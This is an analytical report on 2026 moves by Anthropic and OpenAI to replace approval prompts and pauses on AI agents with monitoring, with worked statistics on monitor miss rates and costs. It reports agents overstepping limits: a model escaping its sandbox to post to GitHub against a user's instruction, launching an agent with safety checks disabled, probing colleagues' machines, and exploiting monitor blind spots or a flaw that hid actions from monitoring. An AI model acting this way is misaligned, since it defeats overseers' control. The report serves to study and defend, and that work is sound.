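A monitor can also be missing even though nobody removed it. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that protection for customers' agents depends on how their software connects to OpenAI's models. The system can stop an agent on some connections but only send alerts on others, and it doesn't cover requests through the Chat Completions interface. A customer could therefore lose the automatic stop after a routine software change. OpenAI advises customers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for consequential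 actions, because its monitoring can miss problems.

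## What happened when monitoring replaced approvals or a pause?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI lifted three limits on AI agents and relied more on monitoring instead. In each case, some things stayed off limits.

| Limit lifted | What replaced it | What stayed off limits |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Approval prompts for most actions in Claude Code | An automatic reviewer | Actions under a deny rule, and sending secrets or private code to outsiders |
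| OpenAI's pause on staff use of a long-running research model | New tests, further training, a monitor of whole sessions, and more control for users | Anything beyond limited internal use |
| OpenAI's pause in reinforcement-learning training | Required monitoring and stronger isolation | Internet access during training of its most advanced models |

### Anthropic changes the default

The new default in Claude Code took effect on August 14, 2026. Users who had chosen a different setting kept it. Customers on the Enterprise plan had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

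Anthropic had spent several months testing whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts." This is a sensible standard for a default, since a default affects average users most. But the standard is low if the average user approves nearly everything, and a team that reviews requests carefully could lose protection by switching to auto mode even if auto mode meets it.

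Besides the experiment with planted commands and the tests by outside companies, Anthropic used real work sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety system had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured harm, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database, and 10 for irreversible damage to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

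Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also lower in auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

### Why the field data can't prove that auto mode is safer

In May and June, users chose their own mode instead of being assigned one at random, so the two groups may have differed in how dangerous their work was. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, who normally uses auto mode but checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do this, the manual group does the most dangerous work and would have more serious accidents even if both kinds of review worked equally well.

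Other differences could make auto mode look worse than it is. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. If auto-mode sessions also contain more actions, each session has more chances to go wrong.

Anthropic also counted harm only among flagged sessions, so the percentages depend on how many sessions the safety system flagged in each mode. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto-mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 72 of the flagged auto-mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but nine more sessions with serious harm. If the system had flagged 1,000 sessions in each mode, auto mode would have 24 such sessions and manual mode would have 63. Anthropic does not give the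 number of sessions behind either percentage, so we can't tell which example is closer to the truth.

The grades are uncertain too. A model graded whether the user had explicitly asked for an action, and auto mode's reviewer often gets the same kind of judgment wrong. It is also unclear how the model classified actions that users never asked for but approved at a prompt. If it counted harm from those actions as unrequested, the 6.3% includes some risks that users knowingly accepted. Anthropic does not report checking the grades against human judgment.

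The data also predates auto mode becoming the default, so it describes people who had chosen auto mode rather than those who got it by default. Anthropic could have learned more by switching a random half of accounts in August and comparing serious harm between the two halves across all sessions, flagged or not.

The field data is useful evidence that auto mode doesn't lead to many more disasters, but it doesn't show that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half.

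### What users still decide themselves

On October 22, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but the figures it has published cover only Claude Code. Mistakes in other work may be harder to undo than a bad code edit, because developers usually have an earlier version of the file.

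Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. The gain in finished work may be smaller, because these customers chose the mode themselves and a pull request is only a proposed change.

It also describes three harmful actions inside the company that the reviewer stopped. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, Claude queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. These cases show that the reviewer can prevent serious harm, but we can't tell from successes alone how often it fails.

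Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, and its customers have added their own exceptions. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, uses auto mode for all his coding but checks Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Gusto limits its agents' permissions before any request reaches the reviewer.

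Anthropic selected these customers to promote the product, so their satisfaction is weak evidence that the product is safe. The exceptions they made are more informative, because even these enthusiastic users kept control of actions that affect other people or are hard to reverse.

Zhou had earlier built a different replacement for approval prompts, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. Auto mode normally leaves out that person, because Claude looks for another route when the reviewer refuses an action. This saves more time, but nobody who knows the project looks at the sensitive actions that the reviewer approves.

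### A research model that kept trying

A failure of OpenAI's tests led it to reconsider a research model that could work on its own for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff had limited access to it, under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often looked for a way around them.

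In one case, a user told the model to post its results only in Slack. The model instead followed the instructions of the public contest it was working on, which asked for entries on GitHub, and spent an hour getting out of its sandbox to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. This did no harm, but if the code had been confidential, the leak would have been permanent.

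OpenAI's tests before releasing the model to staff had not revealed this behaviour, partly because short tests give a model little time to show persistence. The company noticed the behaviour during monitored use and paused access. Monitoring later helped it to lift the pause.

### How acceptable steps add up to a bad result

The existing safeguards mostly checked one action at a time, which can fail. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to arrange a team lunch, and any order above $50 needs the manager's consent. The agent tries to place one order for $360, and the program blocks it. The agent then places eight orders of $45 with the same restaurant, none of which needs consent.

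A monitor that checks each order separately finds nothing wrong. Trajectory-level monitoring evaluates the whole sequence, so it can add the orders up to $360. It can also take into account the refused order, which is the best evidence that the agent is avoiding the rule. Without that refusal, the eight $45 orders might just be lunches that eight colleagues chose for themselves.

A cap on total spending would prevent this problem more reliably than any monitor, but only if someone thought to set one beforehand. Trajectory-level monitoring is most useful when people can't list all the ways harmless steps might combine. Unlike a cap, however, it can't act until a pattern appears. If the monitor needs three small orders to detect the pattern, the agent has already spent $135 when the session pauses. That delay is acceptable for lunch orders, but not when the agent's first step sends out a password.

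OpenAI built a monitor of this kind for the research model. It checks each session, as it runs, for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user. The user then examines the work and can let the session continue if the alarm was false. The monitor therefore replaced a pause on all use of the model with pauses of individual sessions. Its protection still depends on the user recognising when a warning is correct.

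### Four changes and one test

OpenAI made three other changes before it restored access. It wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It trained the model further, including on remembering instructions during long tasks, which it had found its models did badly. It also helped users inspect long sessions and follow what the monitor did more easily.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning the model in recreations of a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited internal access.

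We can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from the monitor. Suppose the original model attempts 20 unwanted actions and the original safeguards miss 75% of them, so 15 get through. After further training, the model attempts only 10, and a new monitor misses 20% of those, so 2 get through. Training alone would have cut the number that got through to 7.5 (10 × 0.75), and the new monitor alone would have cut it to 4 (20 × 0.2). Someone who knows only that the number fell from 15 to 2 can't work out either figure.

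OpenAI doesn't publish even figures equivalent to the 15 and the 2. It also warns that the model would not necessarily attempt the same action in each rerun, because its behaviour is partly random and the recreated situations were imperfect. An action may therefore fail to recur because of chance, better training or a difference in the setting. To separate these effects, OpenAI would have to test all four combinations of the original or retrained model with the old or new monitor, many times each.

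The test was also small and used situations OpenAI already knew about. It provides reasonable evidence that the safeguards would catch a repeat of those failures, but much weaker evidence that they would catch new ones.

### What counts as low severity

Three of the missed actions show how much depends on OpenAI's judgment of severity:

- The model started a second agent session with its safety checks switched off, although the task didn't require this.
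- It logged in to other machines belonging to its user without a good reason, and tried unsuccessfully to get into machines belonging to other employees.
- It issued a command to end every process it had permission to stop on its machine. The command timed out before it took effect.

None of these did serious damage, but the last two would have done more if something else had not blocked them. An organisation that grades misses only by the damage done will underestimate how much the next one could do. It would be safer to grade them by the likely result if the action had succeeded.

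OpenAI reported on July 20, several weeks after access resumed, that it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It does not give the number of sessions, which affects how reassuring this result is. By a standard statistical rule, if there were no serious cases in 300 independent sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, compared with about 0.01% for 30,000 sessions. Both limits hold only if the monitor would notice a serious case.

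The statement covered only this deployment. A day later, OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, which had happened outside it.

Mowshowitz, on the blog thezvi, praises OpenAI for pausing the model and describing its failures openly, but objects that the company resumed use without fixing the main problem. He thinks the model was willing to override its instructions to complete a task, rather than simply forgetting them. A monitor can catch many of its attempts, but a more capable model may learn to make ones that the monitor can't recognise. Mowshowitz also points out that OpenAI doesn't explain why its earlier system noticed the failures only after they had happened.

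This criticism is strongest against relying on monitoring for long. It is weaker against limited use by staff, because OpenAI also tried to change the model's behaviour as well as monitor it. We still lack evidence of how often the retrained model attempts forbidden actions, whether or not anyone stops them.

OpenAI later published a measure closer to this for a different model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor flags only the misbehaviour it detects, so a model that had become better at hiding its misbehaviour would also receive fewer flags. OpenAI also called alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour, which is close to Mowshowitz's position.

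### The training pause of summer 2026

OpenAI made its third substitution in stages after the Hugging Face incident. The company was also concerned about Astra, which was still in development, because early tests suggested it might be able to break into well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or allowed |
| :-- | :-- |
| Late July | Stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then restored a more limited way to execute code |
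| By August 18 | Had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold |
| September | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a new incident |
| October 1 | Resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models, with no internet access in training |

OpenAI lifted the first restrictions in stages. It examined each type of work separately and let it resume only when the new controls were in place, starting with safety and alignment research. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that a significant number of projects involving Astra or cybersecurity were still on hold.

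The conditions for resuming included both monitoring and new limits. OpenAI now required monitoring in training and tests, and it extended that monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It also required stronger sandboxes for model-written code, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and redesigned its networks so that breaking through one barrier would not be enough to reach the internet.

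The largest planned run faced a higher standard. Before going ahead with it, OpenAI wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave as intended and that the safeguards worked. OpenAI did not publish a figure or test result that would end the hold, so outsiders can't check whether the evidence eventually met the standard or OpenAI relaxed it.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under the company's safety rules. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the strictest requirements still applied to work on it.

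### A second pause and an offline return

The new safeguards did not prevent another failure in September, when an internal research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models while it strengthened its defences.

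It is unclear how soon OpenAI paused training after the incident. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* dates the incident to September 2. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says training resumed on October 1 after an 11-day suspension, which would mean the pause began around September 20. Either OpenAI paused the work about 18 days after the incident, or one of the dates is wrong. An 18-day delay would suggest that staff were again slow to act on a warning. Neither report explains how OpenAI noticed the incident, so the incident is not clear evidence for or against the new monitoring.

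Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. This was a demanding test because the attackers were similar to the agents the environments have to contain. But it can't show how many flaws the agents missed, and a later model may be better at finding them.

Training then resumed without internet access, in what OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls an "offline world". Closer monitoring helped to end the pause, but OpenAI combined it with a stricter permanent limit, so the agents had less freedom than before.

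It is unclear whether the largest run has restarted. OpenAI still had it on hold on August 26, and the news reports of the October return describe training of the most advanced models in general but do not mention that run.

The results of an outside review also came out only after training had resumed. METR and Redwood Research carried out the pilot review earlier in the year but published the results on October 22, three weeks after the restart. They had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, BNN Bloomberg reports, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. If monitoring is a condition for resuming work, a flaw that lets agents avoid it could leave them unobserved while the condition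 appears to be met.

OpenAI now puts sandboxes first for models in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring first for models that staff use, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* from November. A model in research may not have finished its safety training, and researchers may deliberately test it with fewer safeguards, so there is less reason to give it freedom with monitoring as the only check.

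## How can the risks of watching and limiting be compared in numbers?

A monitor may block 83% of dangerous actions and only 0.4% of harmless ones. Whether that is accurate enough to replace a limit depends on how many actions it checks, how many of them are dangerous, and how much harm each missed one causes.

### Small error rates at high volume

Suppose a monitor checks 10,000 actions a day and five of them are dangerous. At the rates Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate, a typical day looks like this:

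- **Dangerous actions let through:** 5 × 0.17 = 0.85, or about 310 a year
- **Dangerous actions blocked:** 5 × 0.83 = 4.15
- **Harmless actions blocked:** 9,995 × 0.004 = about 40

The monitor blocks about 44 actions a day, and only about 9% of them are dangerous. This percentage is the monitor's precision. If q is the share of actions that are dangerous, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

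precision = q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f]

Precision changes with q even when the monitor stays the same:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| 50 | 41.5 | 39.8 | 51% |
| 5 | 4.15 | 40.0 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.415 | 40.0 | 1% |

So as agents become safer, a larger share of the monitor's blocks are mistakes. This is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block. If a person had to spend three minutes on each of the day's 44 blocks, the work would take more than two hours.

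This problem is often hard to see in published tests because attacks and anomalies are far more common in them than in real work. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested several detectors, one of which gave a hijacked session a higher risk score than a harmless one about 88% of the time. But if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of that detector's alerts, or one in 13, would be real.

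The precision also depended on the harmless sessions. It was 11.7% when they were all ordinary and 3.9% when they all resembled attacks. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a published monitor that asks an AI model whether each action serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model, the monitor's precision at a 2% attack rate was 32% on one benchmark and 5% on another. An organisation therefore has to calculate precision from its own traffic instead of copying a figure from someone else's test.

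*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports a similar drop for detectors of failed agent runs. About 97% to 99% of their alerts were correct in a test where 87% of the runs had failed. For one detector, the share of correct alerts would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did. The paper recommends setting a detector's threshold by the number of alerts staff can handle.

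### Ten attempts at a 7% miss rate

Even a low miss rate adds up over repeated attempts. If a monitor misses each dangerous attempt with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − m)^n

With a miss rate of 7%, the chance of at least one miss in ten attempts is 52%. The organisation with five dangerous actions a day would reach ten attempts in two days. Keeping the chance below 5% over those ten attempts would require a miss rate of about 0.5%.

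After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, auto mode missed 7% of Apollo Research's made-up attacks. Anthropic warns against treating this as the miss rate for real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the reviewer's weaknesses.

Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose all ten are alike, and the monitor detects that kind of action either every time or never. It then has a 7% chance of missing all ten and a 93% chance of missing none. The average is still 0.7 misses, the same as for independent attempts, but ten misses in a row could do far more damage than an occasional one. An organisation that could recover from one leaked file but not from ten should look especially hard for kinds of action that the monitor consistently misses.

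Limiting the number of attempts also helps. Auto mode hands the decision to a person after three refusals in a row. If the monitor misses 7% of attempts, the chance that at least one of three independent attempts gets through is about 20%, compared with 52% for ten. The benefit depends on the person then making the right decision.

### How little a small test proves

These calculations treat the miss rate as known, but auto mode's 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 actions. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 9% to 30%. With five dangerous actions a day, the monitor could therefore let through about 165 to 550 a year.

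To measure the rate to within two percentage points, Anthropic would need about 1,350 real dangerous actions. The organisation in the example would take nine months to produce that many. Its staff would also have to recognise every one, including those the monitor missed.

A test in which no attack succeeds can be misleading too. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, a rate at which there would be no successes about 5% of the time. In the Trajectory Labs test, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, which suggests an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate.

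Anthropic says the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If a model that resists a scenario once nearly always resists it again, the other nine runs add little information. Counting only the 72 scenarios as independent raises the upper bound to about 4%.

The best estimate is probably between these two bounds. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a standard correction that divides the number of attempts by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of agents that do office work, found a correlation of 0.48 in a pilot. If the same figure applied here, the 720 attempts would be equivalent to about 135 independent ones, and the upper bound would be about 2.2%. This is only a rough guide, because the correlation comes from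 a different test.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran coding agents' solutions under restrictions and found none that failed as a result. For one group of solutions, it puts the upper bound on the rate of such failures at 4.95% if the solutions are independent and 11.29% if only the 25 tasks are independent. Other reports of zero failures should also give both bounds, because they show how much the conclusion depends on the independence assumption.

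Even a correct bound applies only to the kinds of cases tested. Trajectory Labs used attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models it tested, so its result gives no upper bound for attacks adapted to the current models. Kaur also warns that if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, they should be counted as one trial.

Rare harms need much larger tests. By Kaur's calculations, the number of independent trials without a failure needed for 95% confidence is:

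| To show that the harm rate is below | Trials needed |
| :-- | :-- |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The evidence should also be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and who regards releasing an unsafe one as 100 times worse than an unnecessary delay. A test in which no harm occurs would have to reduce the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a harm rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, this takes 915 trials. If "unsafe" means 0.01%, it takes about 92,000. For rare catastrophes, an organisation may therefore never be able to test a monitor enough to justify removing the limit.

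### Comparing the two costs

An organisation can compare a monitor with a limit by estimating the average cost of each per action. It needs these quantities:

- **q** is the share of actions that are dangerous attempts.
- **m** is the share of dangerous attempts that get past the monitor.
- **b** is the share that get past the limit.
- **L** is the loss when one gets through.
- **C(monitor)** and **C(limit)** are the other costs per action, such as computing, staff time, delays and useful work that doesn't get done.

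With the monitor, a dangerous attempt gets through in a share q·m of actions, so the expected loss per action is q·m·L. With the limit, it is q·b·L. Adding the other costs shows that monitoring is preferable when

q·m·L + C(monitor) < q·b·L + C(limit)

If the limit lets less danger through than the monitor does, this is the same as

L < [C(limit) − C(monitor)] / [q(m − b)]

The break-even loss is the extra cost per action of the sandbox divided by the probability that an action is dangerous and the monitor misses it. Suppose one action in 2,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 10% of those. A sandbox would stop all of them, but it costs 50 cents more per action than the monitor because it prevents some useful work. The break-even loss is then $0.50 / (0.0005 × 0.1) = $10,000. The organisation should use the monitor for actions that could do less than $10,000 of damage and the sandbox for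 those that could do more.

If people often switch the limit off, b can be higher than m. When it is, the monitor is the better choice however large the loss, unless it costs more to run.

Other authors have proposed similar formulas. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) assigns one cost to each decision an agent makes alone and a higher cost to each one it escalates, and adds a penalty for the agent's errors. Under the simplest version of the formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an organisation should review every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise.

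That all-or-nothing answer changes if errors spread, for example because an agent builds on its own earlier mistake. Under the extended formula, the best share of actions to review is about a fifth when the expected harm is about a third of the cost of a review, and almost all when it is 80% of that cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* presents this as a conceptual model, so these shares are illustrations. The formula still gives a good reason to review some actions whose expected harm, taken individually, is less than the cost of a review.

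The hardest quantity to estimate is usually q. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's internal monitor raised fewer than one moderate alert per 10,000 coding sessions, but that count includes deliberate tests and leaves out anything the monitor missed. A session also contains many actions, so the figure doesn't give a rate per action.

People may also disagree about which actions to count. The simulated reviewers in Turan's study differed so much that an organisation could double its estimate of q just by changing who labels the actions.

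### When a $3 review is worth it

The same formula can show whether to add a human review to a monitor. A reviewer who earns $60 an hour and spends three minutes on an action costs $3. Suppose again that one action in 2,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 10% of those, and that the reviewer catches half of what the monitor misses. The expected saving per reviewed action is

q × m × 0.5 × L = L / 40,000

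The $3 review is worth its price only if the dangerous action would cost more than $120,000. For an action that would cost $50, the review saves about a tenth of a cent, and for one that would cost $5 million, it saves $125.

Assuming that the review catches half may be too optimistic, because testers in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands refused only 5% of the commands that the automatic reviewer missed. At that rate, the break-even loss rises to $1.2 million. The review would still save $12.50 on an action that could cost $5 million.

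Reviewing all 10,000 daily actions would cost $30,000 a day, so the organisation has to choose which ones to review. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude graded nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents and judged that 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied here, reviewing only the 80 irreversible actions would cost $240 a day. Having far fewer requests to review would also tire the reviewer less.

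This works only if the organisation can tell before an action runs whether it is irreversible. Claude judged the tool calls one at a time and couldn't always see what happened afterwards, so the true share may be higher. Some calls may also have been simulations.

### Where the formula misleads

The calculation for the $3 review assumes that the person catches half of what the monitor misses. That is unlikely if both rely on the same incomplete information. In Wu and colleagues' tests of Caper, five approval systems judged actions from text alone. Between 14.8% and 18.8% of the general tasks still ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval. Combining several of these systems would probably add little protection, because none of them could detect harm hidden in the code a command would run.

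The formula also treats m as fixed, but an agent or attacker may look for actions that the monitor often misses. OpenAI found that a model working for long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots. Suppose a tenth of dangerous attempts exploit a blind spot and always get through, while the monitor misses 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate is then 19%, nearly double the original 10%. Deliberate attempts may also do more damage than accidents, so the expected loss could more than double. For such cases, m should be the monitor's miss rate against the best attack anyone has found.

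A third problem is that an average can hide a loss the organisation couldn't survive. Suppose its agents take ten actions a day that could each cost $5 million. With the same q and m, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 17%, and the $3 review reduces it to about 9%. In the formula, the remaining risk is an expected cost of about $456,000 a year. A large company might accept that, but the first loss would bankrupt a small one. If the harm were to patients or the public, people might not agree on any value for L.

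In these cases, the organisation should first decide what chance of disaster it can accept, then compare only the options that meet that standard. To keep the yearly chance of disaster below 1% in this example, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 0.5%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 550 independent tests without a miss, so removing the agent's access might be much easier.

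Finally, lifting a limit can change q. Users may give a less restricted agent harder tasks, and the agent may attempt things it couldn't do before. If q doubles, the expected loss doubles too, even if the monitor's accuracy stays the same. The agent may also take more actions in total, so the organisation should track total harm as well as harm per action.

Users loosen their supervision over time. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not just stopped paying attention. But a danger rate measured on new users' work may not apply to experienced users' work. An organisation could find out how q changes by lifting the limit on a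 small, randomly chosen share of its work and comparing the results.

### Four actions, four answers

The following examples again assume that one attempt in 2,000 is dangerous. The losses are invented, and an organisation would need to use its own figures.

Version control can restore a tracked file, so a bad edit might cost $50 of someone's time. Even with no monitor, the expected loss is 2.5 cents per edit, so a check that costs more isn't worth it. This supports auto mode's exemption for most edits in the project folder, except for files that other programs act on immediately, such as deployment settings.

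When an agent installs a package, it brings in other people's code, which might steal passwords as soon as it runs. Anthropic's block rules for the reviewer don't cover packages that the project already lists. For a new package, a 10% miss rate is probably too optimistic, because 62.7% of Wu and colleagues' hidden-harm tasks ended in harm in auto mode.

If the monitor missed 63% of harmful packages and each missed package cost $100,000, the expected loss would be about $31 per installation. Installing packages in a sandbox that contains no passwords might reduce the loss from each missed package to $1,000, and the expected loss to about 30 cents per installation. The sandbox is therefore worth using if it costs less than about $31 per installation. It is also likely to protect better than an approval prompt that shows only the package's name.

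**Deleting production data.** Production data is the live data a service depends on, and losing it might cost $5 million. The agent should have no permission to delete it, and a person should approve each deletion after seeing exactly what it would remove. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user asked for a routine database update, but the command for the update also deleted three tables. Auto mode let the command run. Caper first ran it in isolation, detected that the database shrank from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and blocked it.

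Better recovery could justify loosening this limit even if the monitor didn't improve. If tested backups reduced the loss from $5 million to $20,000, the $3 review would save only 50 cents on average, so it would no longer be worth it. But backups don't help if the danger is that someone will copy the data.

Changing the monitor's settings can raise the miss rate for every later action, so the loss from a single action isn't the right measure. Suppose the monitor stops an average of 4.5 of the five dangerous actions attempted each day, and each would cost $10,000. Switching it off would cost an extra $45,000 a day until someone noticed, which would be harder without the monitor's alerts.

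The actions that Anthropic's reviewer should block include disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions. This helps, but it relies on the monitor to protect itself, so removing the agent's access to those settings is safer.

### What evidence should change a limit

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends relaxing approvals when an agent has shown it is reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default." A record without incidents is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous, 3,000 actions contain 1.5 dangerous ones on average, but there is a 22% chance that they contain none, in which case even a monitor that never blocked anything would have a perfect record.

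Planted tests provide better evidence about the monitor because every planted action is dangerous. If the monitor catches 59 out of 59 independent planted actions, its miss rate on that kind of action is probably below 5%. To show that the rate is probably below 1%, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. The organisation still needs the record of real work to estimate how often agents attempt something dangerous.

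Evidence about one kind of action doesn't justify loosening the limits on another. Turan proposes that people delegate decisions one category at a time and keep the power to take each one back. For the four examples, that could mean:

| Action | Starting limit | Evidence for loosening it | Reason to restore or tighten it |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Editing a tracked file | None, except for files that other programs act on | For those files, tests showing that staff can undo an edit's effects | An edit did damage that version control couldn't undo |
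| Installing a package | A sandbox without passwords | A monitor that observes what packages do and catches planted harmful ones | The monitor missed a harmful package, or the agent began using a new source of packages |
| Deleting production data | No permission without a person's approval | Repeated successful restores from backup, and a monitor that sees what a deletion would remove | A restore failed, or the agent tried to delete something nobody had asked it to |
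| Changing the monitor's settings | No access | For adding checks, tests showing that the change can't weaken existing ones; for removing checks, none | Any change weakened the monitor without outside approval |

Before the organisation loosens a limit, it should write down what would justify restoring it. Otherwise, staff who have come to depend on the extra freedom may explain away the first warning.

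An organisation should also retest its monitor whenever the agent gets a new model or a new set of tools, and restore the old limit until the monitor passes. Abbasi and colleagues showed why by hiding the names of tools that their detectors had seen in training. When every tool was unfamiliar, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%, and another's from 4.5% to 74%. The rate for a version trained with some names hidden stayed between 5% and 7%, so better training can prevent much of this increase. But an organisation has to test its own monitor to find out whether it has this problem.

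A single serious failure can justify restoring a limit, but lifting one takes more than a single success. Kaur gives an example of 520 trials meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. If no trial causes harm, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77, and if exactly one does, they are multiplied by 1.54. Neither outcome settles which rate is correct, but the consequences of being wrong are also unequal. Restoring the limit during an investigation delays some work, whereas leaving it off could allow another irreversible loss.
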